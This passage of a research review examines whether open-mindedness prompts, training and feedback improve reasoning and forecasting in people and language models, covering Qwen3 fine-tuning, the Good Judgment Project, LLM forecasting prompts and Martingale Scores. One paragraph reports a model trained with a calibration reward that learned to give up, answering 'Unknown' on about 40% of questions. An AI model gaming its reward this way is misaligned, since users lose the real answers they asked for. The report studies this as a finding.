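Jhaveri and colleagues next asked whether models could learn to test opposites without the prompt. They had Qwen3 models in thinking mode play 1,600 games under the opposites prompt, with rules that differed from those in the test games, and recorded the triples the models proposed and their reasoning. They then removed the advice from the instructions and fine-tuned models on 72,000 examples to produce the same moves. The examples included moves from games the model had failed to solve, because the aim was to teach a way of testing.

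They tried the fine-tuned models on new number games and on the Blicket test, which psychologists designed to study causal reasoning in children. Some objects, the "blickets", turn on a machine. The player puts objects on the machine, sees whether it turns on, and has to work out which objects are blickets and whether turning it on takes at least one blicket, all of them or exactly one. The table shows the percentage of games solved without the opposites prompt. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement over the same model before fine-tuning.

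| Model and training | Number game | Blicket test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no fine-tuning | 21 | 32 |
| Qwen3-8B, own moves under the opposites prompt | 35 | 34 |
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B's ordinary moves | 44* | 36 |
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B's moves under the opposites prompt | 59* | 38 |
| Qwen3-32B, no fine-tuning | 41 | 57 |
| Qwen3-32B, own moves under the opposites prompt | 64* | 77* |

On the number game, models trained on their own prompted moves did about as well without the prompt as untrained models did with it, though the smaller model's improvement narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). The smaller model improved more when trained on the larger model's moves, even those made without the prompt, so some of the benefit came from learning from a better player. Training on the larger model's prompted moves added another 15 points.

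Only the larger model's training clearly carried over to the Blicket test, raising its success rate by 20 points. But the untrained model did even better, reaching 86%, when it received a version of the opposites prompt written for that test. The fine-tuned model reached 85% with the same prompt. None of the smaller model's improvements on the test were significant.

On the Blicket test, the prompt raised success by about nine points on average across five models in thinking mode, though more than half of the gain came from Qwen3-32B. The four models without thinking mode ran significantly more contradicting tests, but their success rose by only 0.3 points, which was not significant. People who followed the instruction to disconfirm also changed their tests without getting better at finding the answer.

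Jhaveri and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned models on two sets of difficult mathematics problems, AIME 2025 and Beyond AIME. When a model answered incorrectly, they told it the answer was wrong and asked it to try again, up to five times. Trying again after such feedback is easier than deciding without it whether an answer needs revising.

| Problems solved within six attempts | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | p |
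|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 33% | 60% | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-8B, Beyond AIME | 30% | 40% | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 73% | 80% | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B, Beyond AIME | 52% | 54% | 0.75 |

Here the smaller model improved significantly and the larger one didn't, the reverse of the Blicket results. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that the larger model had less room to improve. That could explain the larger model's small gains in mathematics, but not why training didn't help the smaller model on the Blicket test, which is much more like the number game.

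The mathematics results may not come from learning to consider opposites. Practice at reasoning over many turns might have helped the model with repeated attempts at a problem, whatever strategy the moves followed. Jhaveri and colleagues did not give the mathematics problems to a model fine-tuned on ordinary moves from the number game, so their results don't rule this out.

### What immediate answers contribute

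In Jhaveri and colleagues' number games and Blicket tests, every test immediately got a truthful answer, and in the mathematics experiment the models were always told when they were wrong. The study never removed this feedback, so it can't show whether the prompts would help less without it, as one would predict from Hogarth's distinction. That prediction is plausible, because thinking of the triple 2, 4, 7 reveals nothing about the hidden rule until somebody says whether it fits.

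The prompts might have helped models interpret the answers as well as choose better tests. Researchers could separate these effects by showing an unprompted model the tests that a prompted model chose, with the answers. If the unprompted model found the rule just as often, the choice of tests would explain the improvement.

Advice on choosing tests may help most when people or models get no feedback on their guesses about the rule. Wason told students when a rule they announced was wrong, which gave them the disconfirming evidence they had failed to look for. Gorman and Gorman withheld this feedback until the end, and the instruction to disconfirm helped. They considered this the critical difference from earlier experiments, though they did not compare the two versions directly. Jhaveri and colleagues' models also got feedback on their tests but not on their guesses, so they had to find their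 own mistakes.

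## Forecasting world events

A player in the number game who tries 2, 4, 7 learns at once whether the sequence fits the rule. A forecaster who gives a government a 70% chance of surviving the year may wait months for the outcome, which is only weak evidence of whether 70% was right. Researchers can still compare forecasts with outcomes to check whether an instruction improved accuracy, which they could not do in the death-penalty experiments.

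### An hour of training

The largest experiments on people come from the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led from 2011 to 2015. It competed in forecasting tournaments funded by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Participants predicted, for example, whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years.

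In the first year, the project randomly assigned people to one of two 45-minute courses or to no training. Scenario training, the closer of the two to a lesson in open-mindedness, taught people to imagine more possible futures, question their assumptions and watch for biases such as expecting too much change. Probability training taught them to start from a reference class, a set of similar past events. To estimate whether a president will lose power within a year, for example, they would first count how often presidents in a similar position have lost it. The course also taught them to average the estimates of polls, models and experts, and warned them about overconfidence and confirmation bias.

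The project later merged the courses and added advice on political analysis, but kept the training under an hour. The table shows average Brier scores for people who attempted more than 30 questions. The tournament added the squared errors for "it happens" and "it doesn't", so its scores on yes-or-no questions are twice what the earlier definition gives, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.5.

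| Year | Training | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | Probability | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2011–12 | Scenario | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2012–13 | Combined | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | Combined, with politics | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | Combined, with politics | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The improvement was statistically significant every year, which is impressive for such a short course because the forecasts continued for eight or nine months afterwards. When Mellers and colleagues analyzed the first year themselves, including less active forecasters, they found that probability training worked somewhat better than scenario training, but scenario training was still better than no training.

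The evidence is less clear about which part of the training helped. In the fourth year, the project asked trained forecasters to tick the principles behind each explanation they wrote. Forecasts that relied on comparison with similar events were more accurate than the rest, and those that drew on other people's perspectives were less accurate. Considering other perspectives may not have caused the lower accuracy, because forecasters chose when to use each principle and may have turned to this one on questions with no obvious precedent. The project also had no group that received only a general reminder to keep an open mind, so its results support a short course of specific steps but don't show whether a reminder alone would help.

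### Practice, teams and scores

The project also randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams. In the first year, another group worked alone but could see how others' forecasts were distributed. This table shows scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of the time each question was open.

| | Year 1, untrained | Year 1, probability training | Year 2, untrained | Year 2, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
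| Alone | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Alone, saw others' forecasts | 0.39 | 0.34 | – | – |
| In a team | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Working in a team improved scores by 0.06 to 0.08, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 for training. Team members shared news and challenged each other's reasons, so forecasters could hear objections they had not thought of. Teams also had extra lessons in giving constructive criticism, so some of their improvement may have come from those lessons.

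In the second year, the project put the best 2% of forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. They scored 0.19 in the same period. Because the project had picked them for their skill, we can't tell from this score how much being in elite teams improved their forecasts. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question, while ordinary team members made 1.6.

The evidence on practice is weaker because people chose how often to revise their forecasts. Those who revised more were more accurate, and in the first year trained people revised slightly more often than untrained people (1.58 forecasts per question against 1.35). Training still predicted accuracy after Mellers and colleagues controlled for the number and timing of forecasts.

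The tournament can't isolate the effect of scoring, since everybody could see their own Brier score. But a year of scored forecasts doesn't seem to have taught untrained people much that they could use the next year. In the second year, untrained people who had already spent a year in the tournament scored 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers. In the third year the untrained veterans did worse than the newcomers, 0.36 against 0.33, but some of those newcomers came from rival research teams and may have been unusually good. Among veterans, the trained group scored 13% better than the untrained group in the second year and 9% better in the third.

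### Open-minded people look for longer

Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013), in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, studied open-mindedness as a trait. In their first study, 183 people saw a screen of scattered objects for four seconds and estimated which type was most common. They could look again as often as they liked. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about actively open-minded thinking looked more often and were more accurate, although scores explained only about 3% of the variation in how often people chose the right type.

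The second study fixed the number of looks at two, five or eight, and the questionnaire no longer predicted accuracy. In the third, 200 people predicted the winners of ten American football games and could request facts about the teams. Open-minded people again asked for more facts. The extra facts helped in the six games that the stronger team won, but in the four upsets the facts were misleading, and people who requested more of them did worse.

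The trait therefore seems to help mainly by making people gather more evidence. Haran and colleagues acknowledge that the second study is a limited test of how fairly people weigh evidence, because nobody has a prior opinion about which shape is most common on a screen.

A correlation between open-mindedness and accuracy doesn't show that telling people to be open-minded would make them better forecasters. The people who scored highly may also have been more patient or more interested in getting the answer right, and an instruction doesn't make people patient. Even an instruction that changed people's attitude would help little if they had no more evidence to look at. The correlation also isn't always present. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) lists open-mindedness among the predictors of accuracy in the Good Judgment tournament, but in the project's four-year analysis of its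 training, the open-mindedness questionnaire did not significantly predict accuracy in any year.

Haran and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which people were told to consider alternatives or argue against themselves before estimating. These instructions modestly improved the match between people's confidence and their accuracy, but they did so by lowering confidence. Lowering an overconfident person's confidence is enough to improve their Brier score.

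### Thirty-eight prompts

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test of such instructions on language models. The researchers gave 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The answers became known in December 2024, months after the models' training data ended, and the models could not search for news.

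The control prompt asked only for a probability. The other 37 added or changed an instruction, usually in a sentence or two. The table shows how some of them changed the Brier score, on the usual scale from 0 to 1. Negative numbers mean better forecasts, and an asterisk marks a change that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of prompts.

| Prompt | What the model had to do | Main analysis | Simpler analysis |
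|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Say how many of 100 similar cases would turn out this way | −0.014 | −0.019* |
| Base rate first | Start from how often similar events have happened | −0.011 | −0.016* |
| Pros and cons | List reasons why the event is likely or unlikely | −0.009 | −0.014 |
| Premortem | Imagine that it happened, then that it didn't, and explain each | −0.008 | −0.013 |
| Deep breath | Take a deep breath | −0.005 | −0.009 |
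| Counterfactual reasoning | Consider what a different past would have changed | −0.004 | −0.009 |
| Simulated debate | Write a debate between two skilled opponents | −0.003 | −0.008 |
| Overconfidence warning | Be cautious and consider uncertainties | 0.000 | −0.004 |
| Anchoring warning | Avoid the influence of initial values or assumptions | +0.001 | −0.005 |
| Bayesian reasoning | State a prior and update it for each piece of information | +0.030* | +0.025* |
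| Propose, evaluate, select | Write five candidate answers and choose the best | +0.033* | +0.028* |

The instructions rank roughly as we would expect from the experiments on people. Asking for base rates helped most, asking for reasons on both sides came next, and warning about bias did almost nothing. But the differences between neighbouring rows are too small to take seriously, and it is hard to conclude much from the result that an instruction to simulate a debate did no better than one to take a deep breath.

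Warning the models about overconfidence didn't make them less confident. On average, their forecasts were 13.7 percentage points away from 50% with the warning and 13.4 without it. Telling them that the forecast was important to the user's career had no effect, and neither did offering a tip.

Both harmful prompts gave detailed procedures, so a specific step isn't always better than a vague one. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing the reasoning. Alternatively, a model with no new information may have counted the same background knowledge several times, once in the prior and again in each "update". Forecasts under the Bayesian prompt did move further from 50%, to an average distance of 19.9 points. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a prompt to reason step by step also made forecasts more extreme, though less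 so, and slightly improved them.

### What 0.01 is worth

These changes look tiny, but a Brier score squares the errors, so a small change in the score can mean a noticeable change in a probability. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and a forecaster says 60%. Her expected score is:

0.7 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.22

If she says 70% instead, her expected penalty is 0.21. Correcting a ten-point error therefore lowers the expected penalty by 0.01. When the error is larger, a smaller correction achieves the same improvement. Someone who is 20 points off gains 0.01 by moving less than three points closer, because an error adds its square to the expected penalty, and 0.20² − 0.173² is about 0.01.

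The gain from the base-rate prompt is also equal to a large part of a year's progress in AI forecasting. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year on ForecastBench. On the same scale, the Good Judgment Project's training improved people's forecasts by roughly 0.01 to 0.025. If the gain from the prompt was real, adding one sentence helped these models about as much as that hour-long course helped people.

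### Two analyses of the same forecasts

Whether the base-rate prompt's gain of 0.016 was real depends on which analysis one believes. In the simpler one, Schoenegger and colleagues averaged each prompt's change from the control and treated its 390 or so forecasts as independent. If they were, the gain would be three times its standard error, and so unlikely to be luck. But the forecasts came from four models answering the same 100 questions, and a prompt that happens to suit a question may help all four. If the models' changes were perfectly correlated, there would in effect be only 100 observations, and the gain would be one and a half times its standard error, which could easily be luck.

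Schoenegger and colleagues give more weight to their main analysis because it allowed for differences between questions and between models. In that analysis, no prompt significantly improved accuracy. However, the paper describes the 37 estimates as differences from the control prompt, yet they add up to almost exactly zero, and each is about 0.005 less favourable than in the simpler analysis. One would expect this if the analysis had compared each prompt with the average of all 37 instead of with the control. The average prompt beat the control by about 0.005, and such a comparison would hide that shared gain.

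The published p-values also appear to have been corrected twice for multiple comparisons. With a single correction, the best prompt's p-value is 0.13 rather than 0.77. That is still not significant, so the conclusion holds, but the evidence against any benefit is weaker than it appears in the paper.

The control may have been a poor prompt, and almost anything that made the models write more before answering may have helped a little. Asking them to repeat the question improved the score by 0.011 in the simpler analysis, about as much as asking for reasons on both sides. If this explanation is right, the content of the open-minded prompts mattered less than having a prompt at all.

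### Longer prompts and agents that search

Schoenegger and colleagues then combined the more promising prompts and added others from earlier research and from automatic prompt generators. They tested these 18 longer prompts on the same 100 questions, using the original four models and two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. No prompt significantly improved accuracy in either analysis after correction.

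One of the 18 prompts was close to a full exercise in actively open-minded thinking. The model had to give reasons why the answer might be no, give reasons why it might be yes, rate their strength, make a forecast, and then check whether the forecast was too confident. This prompt improved the score by 0.004 in the simpler analysis and worsened it by the same amount in the main one. A prompt written by experienced human forecasters, which asked for odds under several imagined conditions, made forecasts worse by 0.023 in the main analysis. Combining base rates with step-by-step reasoning improved the score by only 0.007 in the simpler analysis, although each had improved it by 0.016 alone. The best prompts' first results were probably partly luck.

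All of these models are old, and they were forecasting from memory. Some of the questions gave them almost nothing to reason about, such as whether an airport in Clermont-Ferrand would be warmer on one December day than a week earlier. Haran and colleagues' results suggest that open-mindedness should matter more when the forecaster can look for evidence.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested something like this with an agent that searches the web for up to ten steps. At each step, one version updated a written record of its current probability, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open. The other version searched the same way but kept no record. On questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, the record cut the Brier score of Gemini 3.1 Pro from about 0.045 to 0.025. Gemini 3 Flash also improved, but GPT-5.4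 did not.

That is a cut of more than 40%, whereas the best of the 38 prompts lowered the score by less than a tenth. It isn't clear that listing evidence on both sides was responsible, because the record also held a probability and a list of open questions, which could have led to better searches. Murphy noticed that repeated runs of the two Gemini models agreed with each other much more when the models kept the record, so it may have helped mainly by making them less erratic. An explicit Bayesian calculation again did worse than the looser method.

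### How good the models are

Forecasting models improved considerably between these two experiments. In October 2025, the best model on ForecastBench scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081. The Forecasting Research Institute later extrapolated in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the two would draw level in November 2026. They may have done so sooner, since the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026.

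The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on more recent questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that this compares improving models with a fixed human record. The company grew out of the project and sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. But the institute acknowledges the same limitation and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

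The gap also depends on the type of question. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) put superforecasters at about 0.039 on market questions and the best AI at 0.059. Many AI systems see the current market price before they answer these questions, which makes a good score less impressive. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated in August that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten the price after correcting for the number tested. In Murphy's experiment, both Gemini models did worse than the market price until they kept a record of the evidence. The most useful instruction for a forecaster who has seen the price might be to keep to it unless there is a strong reason to deviate.

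### Training on what happened

A model can also learn directly from outcomes, without advice on how to think. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into forecasting questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. They removed questions that were unclear or gave away the answer, which left about 52,000. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model in thinking mode, on these questions by reinforcement learning, in which the model tried each question several times and the training made higher-scoring attempts more likely.

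For each question, the model gave an answer and a probability q that it was right. Part of its reward was a version of the Brier score in which higher is better:

- 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer was right
- −q² if it was wrong

Chandak and colleagues trained a model with a reward that depends on both correctness and confidence. An answer given with 80% confidence, for example, earns 0.96 if it is right and loses 0.64 if it is wrong. With this reward alone, the model learned to answer "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, because guessing on hard questions earns little more than giving up. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, stated with 10% confidence, earns an average of 0.01, while giving up earns zero. Adding one point for every correct answer raises that average to 0.11, and with this combined reward the model said "Unknown" only about 4% of the time. Rewarding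 only correct answers made the model so badly calibrated that it scored worse than if it had always given zero confidence.

Rewarding calibrated uncertainty produced a model that stopped looking for answers. Any instruction that praises doubt for its own sake carries the same risk. The combined reward gave the best accuracy and preserved calibration.

Chandak and colleagues tested the final model on 302 questions about events between May and August 2025, drawn from news outlets they had not used in training. It had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model about fifteen times its size. Its confidence also became better calibrated on tests of factual knowledge and science, where knowing recent news would not help much, so it seems to have learned something general about when to be confident. But in a separate comparison, training only on open-ended questions did not improve forecasts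 on yes-or-no questions, so the final training also included 2,000 yes-or-no questions.

The experiment doesn't show whether the model became more open-minded, considering more alternatives before answering, or just learned which kinds of guess tend to be right. Chandak and colleagues also didn't try an open-minded prompt on the same questions, so the experiment doesn't directly compare instruction with training. Still, comparing their results with those of Schoenegger and colleagues suggests that the model learned things from outcomes that it could not have learned from a sentence in a prompt.

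The pattern looked almost reversed for people in the Good Judgment Project. An hour of instruction helped them, but a year of outcomes alone did not visibly help. The number of outcomes may explain the difference. A forecaster who says 60% for events that happen 70% of the time would need about 84 such forecasts before the ten-point gap was twice its standard error and she could be fairly sure it wasn't chance. In the project's first year, the average participant answered 48 questions, at all levels of confidence.

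## One critical-thinking prompt in three domains

Schoenegger et al. tested many prompts on one kind of question, while He et al. tested one general critical-thinking prompt on three kinds: forecasts, contested opinions, and decisions about conference papers. The models and the prompt's wording stayed the same, so any difference in the results should come from the questions or from how well the Martingale Score suits them.

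### Why an ideal reasoner's beliefs don't drift

Suppose a mechanic is 60% sure that a car won't start because its battery is flat. Her tester reads "flat" for 90% of flat batteries and 20% of good ones, so the probability that it will read "flat" is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. By Bayes' rule, that reading would raise her confidence to about 87%, and its absence would lower it to about 16%. Her average confidence after the test, weighted by the probability of each result, is 0.62 × 0.87 + 0.38 × 0.16 = 0.60, the same as before the test.

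An ideal Bayesian's expected future belief equals her present belief, which is called the martingale property. If the mechanic expected the test to leave her 70% confident on average, she would already have reason to be 70% confident. She can know that the test will change her confidence a lot, but she can't expect it to raise her confidence on average.

Belief entrenchment violates this property, because beliefs that start high tend to rise and beliefs that start low tend to fall. To detect it, He and colleagues take the change in belief on each question, Δb, and fit a straight line that predicts it from the starting belief, b. The slope of that line is the Martingale Score:

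Martingale Score = Cov(Δb, b) / Var(b)

Var(b) is the variance of the starting beliefs. Cov(Δb, b) is the covariance, which is positive if beliefs that start above average also tend to rise more than average:

Cov(Δb, b) = E[Δb × b] − E[Δb] × E[b]

Here E means the average over all questions. On the questions where an ideal Bayesian starts at 0.7, her changes in belief average zero, so 0.7 times those changes also averages zero. The same is true for every other starting belief, so E[Δb × b] and E[Δb] are both zero, and therefore the slope is too. But a slope of zero doesn't imply that someone is an ideal Bayesian. Someone who added five points to every belief would also have a slope of zero, even though her next change would be easy to predict.

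The table works through four invented beliefs, whose starting average is 0.5.

| Start | End | Change | Start minus average | Product of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.3 | 0.015 |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | +0.05 | −0.1 | −0.005 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | −0.05 | +0.1 | −0.005 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | +0.05 | +0.3 | 0.015 |

The products add up to 0.02, and the squares of the fourth column add up to 0.20, so the score is 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.10. Two of the beliefs moved towards the middle, but the two extreme ones moved outwards and have more weight in the score.

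A score of 0.10 means that the gap between two beliefs tends to grow by a tenth. He and colleagues' scores for step-by-step reasoning are per step, so the effect can compound. After five steps at that rate, beliefs of 40% and 60% would be about 32 points apart on average instead of 20.

### Forecasts, opinions and conference papers

The forecasting questions came from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and Polymarket, a betting market, and their answers became known only after the models' training data ended. The opinions came from r/ChangeMyView, and models had to think of any counterarguments themselves rather than respond to ones supplied by someone else. The papers were submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Each model played the area chair, who decides whether to accept a paper, and saw the abstract, the reviews and the authors' replies.

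He and colleagues tested six models, all old by late 2026: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, two from DeepSeek (R1 and V3) and two versions of Llama 4 (Scout and Maverick). Each reasoned either step by step or in a debate between two copies of itself that took opposite sides. It did so under three conditions:

- no system prompt;
- a critical-thinking prompt, which told the model to remember that it might be wrong, to be critical of its earlier opinion, and to "be very cautious about reinforcing your existing beliefs";
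- a prior-conforming prompt, which told it to give only arguments for its existing belief and not even hint at the opposite view.

GPT-4o also acted as the judge. It read each model's reasoning and, after every step, estimated the probability that the answer was "yes". He and colleagues used a judge because models' self-reported confidence is often unreliable.

No model could look anything up or learn whether it was right, so feedback can't explain any difference between the domains. The amount of evidence might explain one, because only the paper decisions came with other people's arguments.

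### What the prompt changed

He and colleagues report that the critical-thinking prompt reduced entrenchment in forecasting but not on r/ChangeMyView or in decisions about papers. The paper doesn't give averages in the form used below, so they were calculated for this report from its published scores for each model's step-by-step reasoning.

| | No prompt | Critical thinking | Prior-conforming |
|---|---|---|---|
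| **All six models** | | | |
| Forecasts | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.062 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
| Papers | 0.086 | 0.087 | −0.002 |
| **Without Gemini 2.0 Flash** | | | |
| Forecasts | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.067 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.113 |
| Papers | 0.083 | 0.089 | −0.019 |

Averaged across all six models, the critical-thinking prompt cut the forecasting score by about 40%. But more than 90% of that drop came from Gemini, whose score fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the average for the other five barely changed. Entrenchment in forecasting fell in three models and rose in the other three. The average fall of 0.013 was about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

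Gemini was also the only model that He and colleagues ran at a temperature of 1.0, which makes output more random than the 0.1 they used for the others. The large drop may be real, but it would be more convincing if it had appeared in repeated runs or in another model.

He and colleagues' own regression, which combined the domains and both ways of reasoning, also found only a small, non-significant difference between the critical-thinking prompt and no prompt. The claim that the prompt helped with forecasts but not elsewhere therefore depends largely on one model.

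The debates show a different pattern, again calculated from the published scores. With the critical-thinking prompt, the average fell from 0.092 to 0.041 on r/ChangeMyView but rose from 0.123 to 0.165 on papers. In forecasting, it was slightly below zero with or without the prompt. Only one of the six r/ChangeMyView scores was statistically significant in either condition, so these averages are very uncertain, and the debates alone are weak evidence that the prompt helps with opinions.

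The difference between domains is more reliable than the effect of the prompt. In step-by-step reasoning, every model scored higher on r/ChangeMyView than in forecasting under all three conditions. The regression also put forecasting lowest, but it ranked papers above opinions. Value content alone therefore doesn't explain the gap, because deciding whether a paper is good enough for a conference has little to do with morality. He and colleagues suggest that the gap depends on whether a question turns on facts or on judgment.

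Debate was the closest thing in the study to a specific step, because it makes a model argue both sides. In the regression, debate was associated with less entrenchment overall. In the calculated averages without a system prompt, this was clear only in forecasting, where the score was −0.014 in debates and 0.031 in step-by-step reasoning. On opinions the two scores were almost equal, and on papers the score was higher in debates. Beliefs also changed less in debates, so a turn in a debate may not be comparable with a step of reasoning.

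### Whether training has already absorbed the gain

He and colleagues suggest that the effect is weak because recent models' training already provides most of what a critical-thinking prompt could add. They think a bad prompt can still do harm, and in the regression, entrenchment was much higher with the prior-conforming prompt than in the other two conditions.

The prior-conforming prompt also had uneven effects. It doubled the average score in forecasting but raised it only slightly on r/ChangeMyView. On papers, it made three models' scores negative, which is odd for a prompt to defend their first view. He and colleagues report an average of 0.086 for step-by-step reasoning about papers, but their published scores average 0.086 only if the minus signs are ignored. With the signs, the average is 0.057.

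The two prompts also differ in how specific they are. The prior-conforming prompt lists which arguments to include and which to leave out, so a model can follow it by omitting half of the arguments. The critical-thinking prompt mostly describes an attitude, so the model has to work out what being critical involves. The harmful prior-conforming prompt may therefore have had more effect because it was easier to follow, and not because training had left little room for improvement. An equally specific critical-thinking prompt would instruct the model to give the strongest arguments against its first view before answering.

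The explanation also can't be that little entrenchment remained, because every model had a significantly positive entrenchment score on r/ChangeMyView in step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models that had learned to write long reasoning before answering, was the least entrenched overall. Its scores on r/ChangeMyView were 0.050 without a prompt, 0.051 with the critical-thinking prompt and 0.053 with the prior-conforming one. Training may have made R1 resistant to both prompts, or it may not have followed them closely.

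More recent evidence suggests there was still a good deal to gain. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) tested nine models on puzzles about invented creatures. In a simple example, a model might be told that kitylus normally hum and that Atool is a kitylu, asked whether Atool hums, and then told that Atool is an exception. Because the creatures are invented, a model can't answer from memory, and a program can work out the right answer after each new fact.

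Sadhu and colleagues compared a model's accuracy when a new fact supported its current answer with its accuracy when the fact overturned that answer. On puzzles about general rules and exceptions, GPT-5.1 was 94 percentage points less accurate when the fact overturned its answer, and it was right in only 3.5% of those cases. For Qwen3-32B, the gap was 67 points without thinking mode and about 1 point with it.

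Training had not removed this bias from models that answered straight away. It had given Qwen3-32B the ability to avoid the bias, but the model could use it only in thinking mode. Longer reasoning isn't always enough. GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering, yet it had a gap of 67 points. It identified 95% of the overturning facts as weakening its answer but gave the right new answer only 20% of the time. Telling such a model to look for contrary evidence would probably not help much, because it already identifies that evidence. It might do better if told to check whether its final answer agrees with its assessment of the new fact.

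Sadhu and colleagues didn't test a critical-thinking prompt, so their results don't show whether one could have had the same effect as thinking mode. A more direct test of He and colleagues' explanation would be to give the prompt to successive versions of one model during training. If training produces the same gain as the prompt, the prompt should help early versions and gradually stop helping later ones.

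### Whose belief the judge reports

GPT-4o, the judge, had instructions to give its own assessment as an independent observer, including a first belief before any of the reasoning. The starting belief is therefore GPT-4o's own view of the question, and the score measures whether another model's reasoning tends to push GPT-4o further in the direction it already leaned.

This may explain the negative scores on papers. Suppose GPT-4o initially predicts rejection, while the tested model favours acceptance from the start and argues only for it. GPT-4o's belief will probably move away from its starting point towards acceptance, which will lower the score even though the tested model never questioned its own view.

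The judge also received all the steps at once. It was told to base each belief only on the steps up to that point, but seeing the conclusion may still influence its first number, which would artificially raise the score. For example, if a chain of reasoning ends in a confident "yes" and this leads the judge to start at 55% instead of 50%, the starting belief will seem to predict the rise that follows. Researchers could prevent this by showing the judge one step at a time or asking for the first belief in a separate conversation.

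He and colleagues compared GPT-4o's beliefs with those of three other judge models and two people. The correlations were 0.75 to 0.78 for the models, and 0.88 and 0.72 for the people, who each assessed at most 20 problems. The researchers conclude that judge bias is very unlikely to explain their findings.

The judges agree well about the beliefs themselves, but the score depends on how those beliefs change. Two judges can agree that one claim is likely and another unlikely, and still disagree about whether a particular step should raise a belief by three points or lower it by two. Calculating the Martingale Score separately with each judge and comparing the results would be more informative.

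### Random error in the starting belief

Random error in the judge's readings biases the score in a way that hides entrenchment, because it makes a belief seem to move against its starting position. If the judge happens to put the starting belief too high, the next reading will probably be lower, and the belief will seem to have fallen. The opposite happens if the first reading is too low.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, worked out the size of this error. If errors in different readings are independent, the measured slope with many readings is:

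Measured slope = (C − σ²) / (V + σ²)

C is the true covariance between beliefs and their changes, V is the variance of the true beliefs, and σ is the typical size of the reading error. For an ideal Bayesian, C is zero, so any error makes the measured slope negative.

Suppose true beliefs have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, so V = 0.0625. With reading errors of 5 points, an ideal Bayesian would score about −0.04 and appear to overreact. A reasoner with a true score of 0.10 would score 0.06, or just 0.01 if the errors were 7.5 points.

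Random error of this kind can't have produced the positive scores that He and colleagues found, which makes their evidence of entrenchment stronger. But it could have distorted the comparisons. Forecasts may have scored lower than opinions partly because the judge read them less consistently, or because the beliefs were less spread out. A prompt that makes models hedge could also make their reasoning harder to read as a probability, which would lower the score without making the models more open-minded.

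To correct for this, Akke and colleagues used the belief from one step earlier:

Corrected score = Cov(Δbₜ, bₜ₋₁) / Cov(bₜ, bₜ₋₁)

Here bₜ is the current belief, bₜ₋₁ is the previous one, and Δbₜ is the next change. A random error in measuring bₜ₋₁ does not recur in later measurements, so it can't create a false link with Δbₜ. Akke and colleagues checked the method on a simulated ideal reasoner whose beliefs they measured with random error. The ordinary score was −0.035, and the corrected score was 0.002, which was indistinguishable from zero. Researchers could apply the same correction to He and colleagues' step-by-step results, which include a belief for every step.

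Akke and colleagues applied the corrected score to five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose experiments in chemistry and biology. In one task, a model picked combinations of ingredients, temperature and concentration for a reaction, received the result for each, and chose the next batch. A judge model read the model's reasoning and estimated how likely each option was to be part of the best combination.

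These models' corrected scores were negative throughout, which means that the models reacted too strongly to new results, the opposite of entrenching. Their beliefs changed about three times as much after the first batch as after later ones. The same happened when Akke and colleagues replaced the chemical names with generic labels or removed the chemistry altogether. The researchers also found overreaction when they inferred beliefs from the models' choices, without the judge. This check matters because the correction removes only random error, so a judge that consistently exaggerated the models' enthusiasm could still make them appear to overreact.

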